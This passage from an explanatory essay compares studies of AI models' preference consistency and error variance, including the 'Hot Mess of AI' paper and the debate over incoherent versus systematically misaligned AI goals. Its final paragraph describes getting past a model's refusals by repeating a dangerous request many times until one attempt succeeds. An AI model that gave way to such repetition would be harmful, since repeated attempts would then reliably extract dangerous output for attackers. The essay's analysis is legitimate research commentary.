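| High certainty | The model also chooses each favourite with at least 90 percent probability | 8 of 60 |
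| Random utility | The probabilities could come from drawing a fixed ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

Far more sets fit one ranking (36) than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, only about one set in 400 would fit. But a bias towards one position could also create a ranking. If A always appears before B and C, and B before C, a model that always chooses whichever act appears first will seem to rank them A, B, C. Reversing the presentation order would then reverse the ranking.

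Something like this may have happened in a few sets. In one, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven, then as the second least bad after the researchers swapped the order within each pair. Overall, swapping the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results still changed at three of the six levels of severity.

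The random-utility standard bears on a more basic question, which is whether a language model resembles an individual or a crowd. A model that has learned from millions of writers might answer as one character now and as another later, each with a fixed ranking. Condorcet's paradox shows that such a crowd can produce a majority cycle. Its choices must still satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

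for any three options, along with further conditions when there are seven. Most sets failed, so switching between consistent characters does not explain them. The standard is hard on confident choosers, however, because probabilities of 99, 99 and 97 percent already break the limit.

Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues combined all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and the random-utility standard. Gemini had failed the random-utility standard in every one of its 12 sets when they were analyzed separately.

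| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | Opposite cycle |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

Pooling inconsistent answers removes two cycles here, although pooling choices from consistent animals can create one. The same problem could affect the fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues, who also averaged over presentation orders. Reporting each order separately would help test this. If order changed the answers only where the fitted utilities were almost equal, indifference would be a reasonable explanation. If it also reversed preferences between outcomes with very different utilities, averaging would have removed a real inconsistency from the results.

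Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models because they could not extract probabilities after a model had reasoned. Given the ladder results, the models might have been more consistent with reasoning on.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

The other meaning of coherence concerns repeated attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They used a standard result in statistics:

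error = bias² + variance

A model's bias is the distance between its average attempt and the target, and its variance measures how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of total error that comes from variance.

| Attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 and 111 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
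| 99 and 103 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The last model is by far the most accurate, but its error-incoherence is much higher than the top-row model's. The ratio can therefore rise while the total error falls, and perhaps even while both parts of the error fall.

In the version for multiple-choice questions, the error of each attempt is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 90 percent in one attempt and 10 percent in another. The average error is 1.20. The two attempts combine into a prediction of 50 percent, which has an error of 0.69. This is the bias term, and the remaining 0.51 is variance, so error-incoherence is 42 percent. If both attempts had given the correct answer a probability of 30 percent, the average error would also have been 1.20, but all of it would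 have been bias.

### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave in situations that matter for safety. For the software repairs, they recorded which of a project's automated tests each attempt passed.

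Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning and on repairs that took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts.

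Even this comparison does not show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it has become confused partway through a problem. To test whether longer reasoning is the cause, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves, as Pettibone did when he limited how long people could look at the options. Hägele and colleagues did this by raising the models' reasoning budgets. Error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, although it should have risen if longer reasoning simply made models less consistent.

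As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), their accuracy improved on all questions. Error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, because bias shrank faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a simpler experiment with a clearer result, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking repeated steps downhill. Each model learned to predict the program's next step, then had to follow its own predictions from a new starting point. Larger models ended nearer the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The models seem to have learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. They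 learned by imitation, however, and rewarding them for reaching the lowest point might have corrected more of their errors along the way.

When the researchers averaged the probabilities from up to 32 o4-mini attempts at each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and bias did not change. For example, if one answer has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 16, its error-incoherence is 80 percent. Averaging 4 answers reduces the variance to 4 and error-incoherence to 50 percent, and averaging 32 reduces them to 0.5 and 11 percent. An agent can't average its actions this way once it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

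### The dispute over error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post, they describe failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer.

Critics objected to the word "incoherence." *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the technical definition is uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity switch between that definition and the ordinary meaning. A comment on the post adds that the measure has little or nothing to do with being an incoherent reasoner. The measure does give odd results. A broken program that answers "B" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero, while an expert whose rare mistakes are all random slips scores 100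 percent.

The debate came to focus on a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so almost all of its error is variance. A critic asked whether this should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. Sohl-Dickstein also expects measured trends in the components of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

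Sohl-Dickstein is right that such a tiny bias is good news on the measured task, but the ratio alone does not show how large the bias is. Bias also depends on the target it is measured against. These experiments measured distance from targets the researchers had set, such as correct answers and working code, and did not measure the models' own goals. A model could answer science questions almost perfectly and still have a harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where developers have trained a model towards the wrong objective, but they do not think their tasks had this problem to any meaningful degree.

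*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results cannot settle the question because they also fit a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models being tested. For example, the results of any process that adds a little random error at every step will scatter more after a hundred steps than after ten, and variance will make up more of the error unless bias grows as quickly. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives a similar reason to expect its own results, but its experiments did not test this or any other mechanism.

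*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues against treating incoherence as a single problem, because the failures behind it have different causes and need different fixes.

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks. Measuring the trend with length again is therefore more important, because total error may have fallen a great deal while the ratio may have risen or fallen.

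### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, measured reliability without dividing error into parts. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four closely related versions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent when succeeding at least once was enough, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

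Part of this gap comes from how probabilities multiply. If a model has an independent 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly, it will get four in a row right 89 percent of the time, and 20 in a row only 54 percent of the time. An agent that must complete many easy steps can therefore fail often, even if it rarely fails at any one of them.

Scores on these questions also overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak points, so they kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore better evidence that such weak points exist than of how common they are.

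Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This resembles the early noise in models of the brain, because more careful thought cannot recover a detail that the chooser never registered.

### Looking for adaptive inconsistency

The preference tests leave out most of the conditions that made inconsistency adaptive in animals. Their questions are hypothetical, so a model's answer doesn't use up a budget or affect which options come next. The forager that chose S over M, M over L and L over S had a different opportunity cost of time in each environment, but nothing comparable changes between two questions about kayaks and cars. Budgets and queues may well produce sensible reversals in trained agents, but they cannot explain dips in the ladders or reversals caused by the order of the options.

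Noise and limited computation may still cause the inconsistencies, and the gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models fit that explanation. But inconsistency caused by noise may bring no benefit. Howes and colleagues showed that a chooser that used decoys earned more than one that ignored them. None of the language-model studies makes such a comparison, because outcomes such as a pet parrot or a change in the law have no agreed value. Researchers could instead use gambles with known payoffs and compare a model's earnings with those of a version trained to ignore the order of the options.

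Order could also be a useful clue. If people tend to write the better option first, a model that favors the first option is using real evidence, as the forager did when it saw a smaller fruit of the same kind. To test this, researchers could tell the model that a coin toss had decided the order. The model should then stop favoring the first option if it had been making a sensible inference, but not if it was simply biased. A seller who knew about the habit could still exploit it by putting the more profitable product first.

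The starling experimenters compared birds at the same level of hunger. In a related test, Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions inside long records of software work, and the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed stable. But those records gave the models no reason to value the options differently, so the test was more about whether distraction changes a model's preferences than about whether its state does.

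State matters more in the software repairs that Hägele and colleagues studied. One random early step can lead two agents to see different files and try different fixes. Their final results may then differ widely even if both agents would respond identically to the same situation. To equalize state, researchers could save an agent partway through a repair, restart many copies from that point and compare their next actions. If the copies agreed at each saved point, that would mean the agent had a consistent policy and small early differences had grown. Disagreement would be inconsistency within one state, which was not significant in the starlings with equalized food intake.

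The preference studies also offered only pairs of options. Without an inferior third option, they did not test IIA or regularity, the rules at the centre of the animal experiments. A suitable test would let an agent choose between two tools for a real task, with and without a worse third tool, while holding its remaining time and money constant. It could also vary whether the third tool would still be available later, much as Latty suggested doing with animals' food. The agent's inconsistency would look adaptive if its preference changed only when the third tool could serve as a backup, and more like an ordinary decoy effect if its preference changed either way.

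Variation between attempts can be useful when a user can check the answers and pick out the good ones. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, whereas a model that gives the same wrong answer every time never will. No model in these studies was told whether its first attempt or its best one would count. If the variation were adaptive, it should shrink when only the first attempt counts.

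The same variation helps an attacker. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who submits the request 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. An attacker can therefore exploit the model without a money pump, by repeating the request until it answers.
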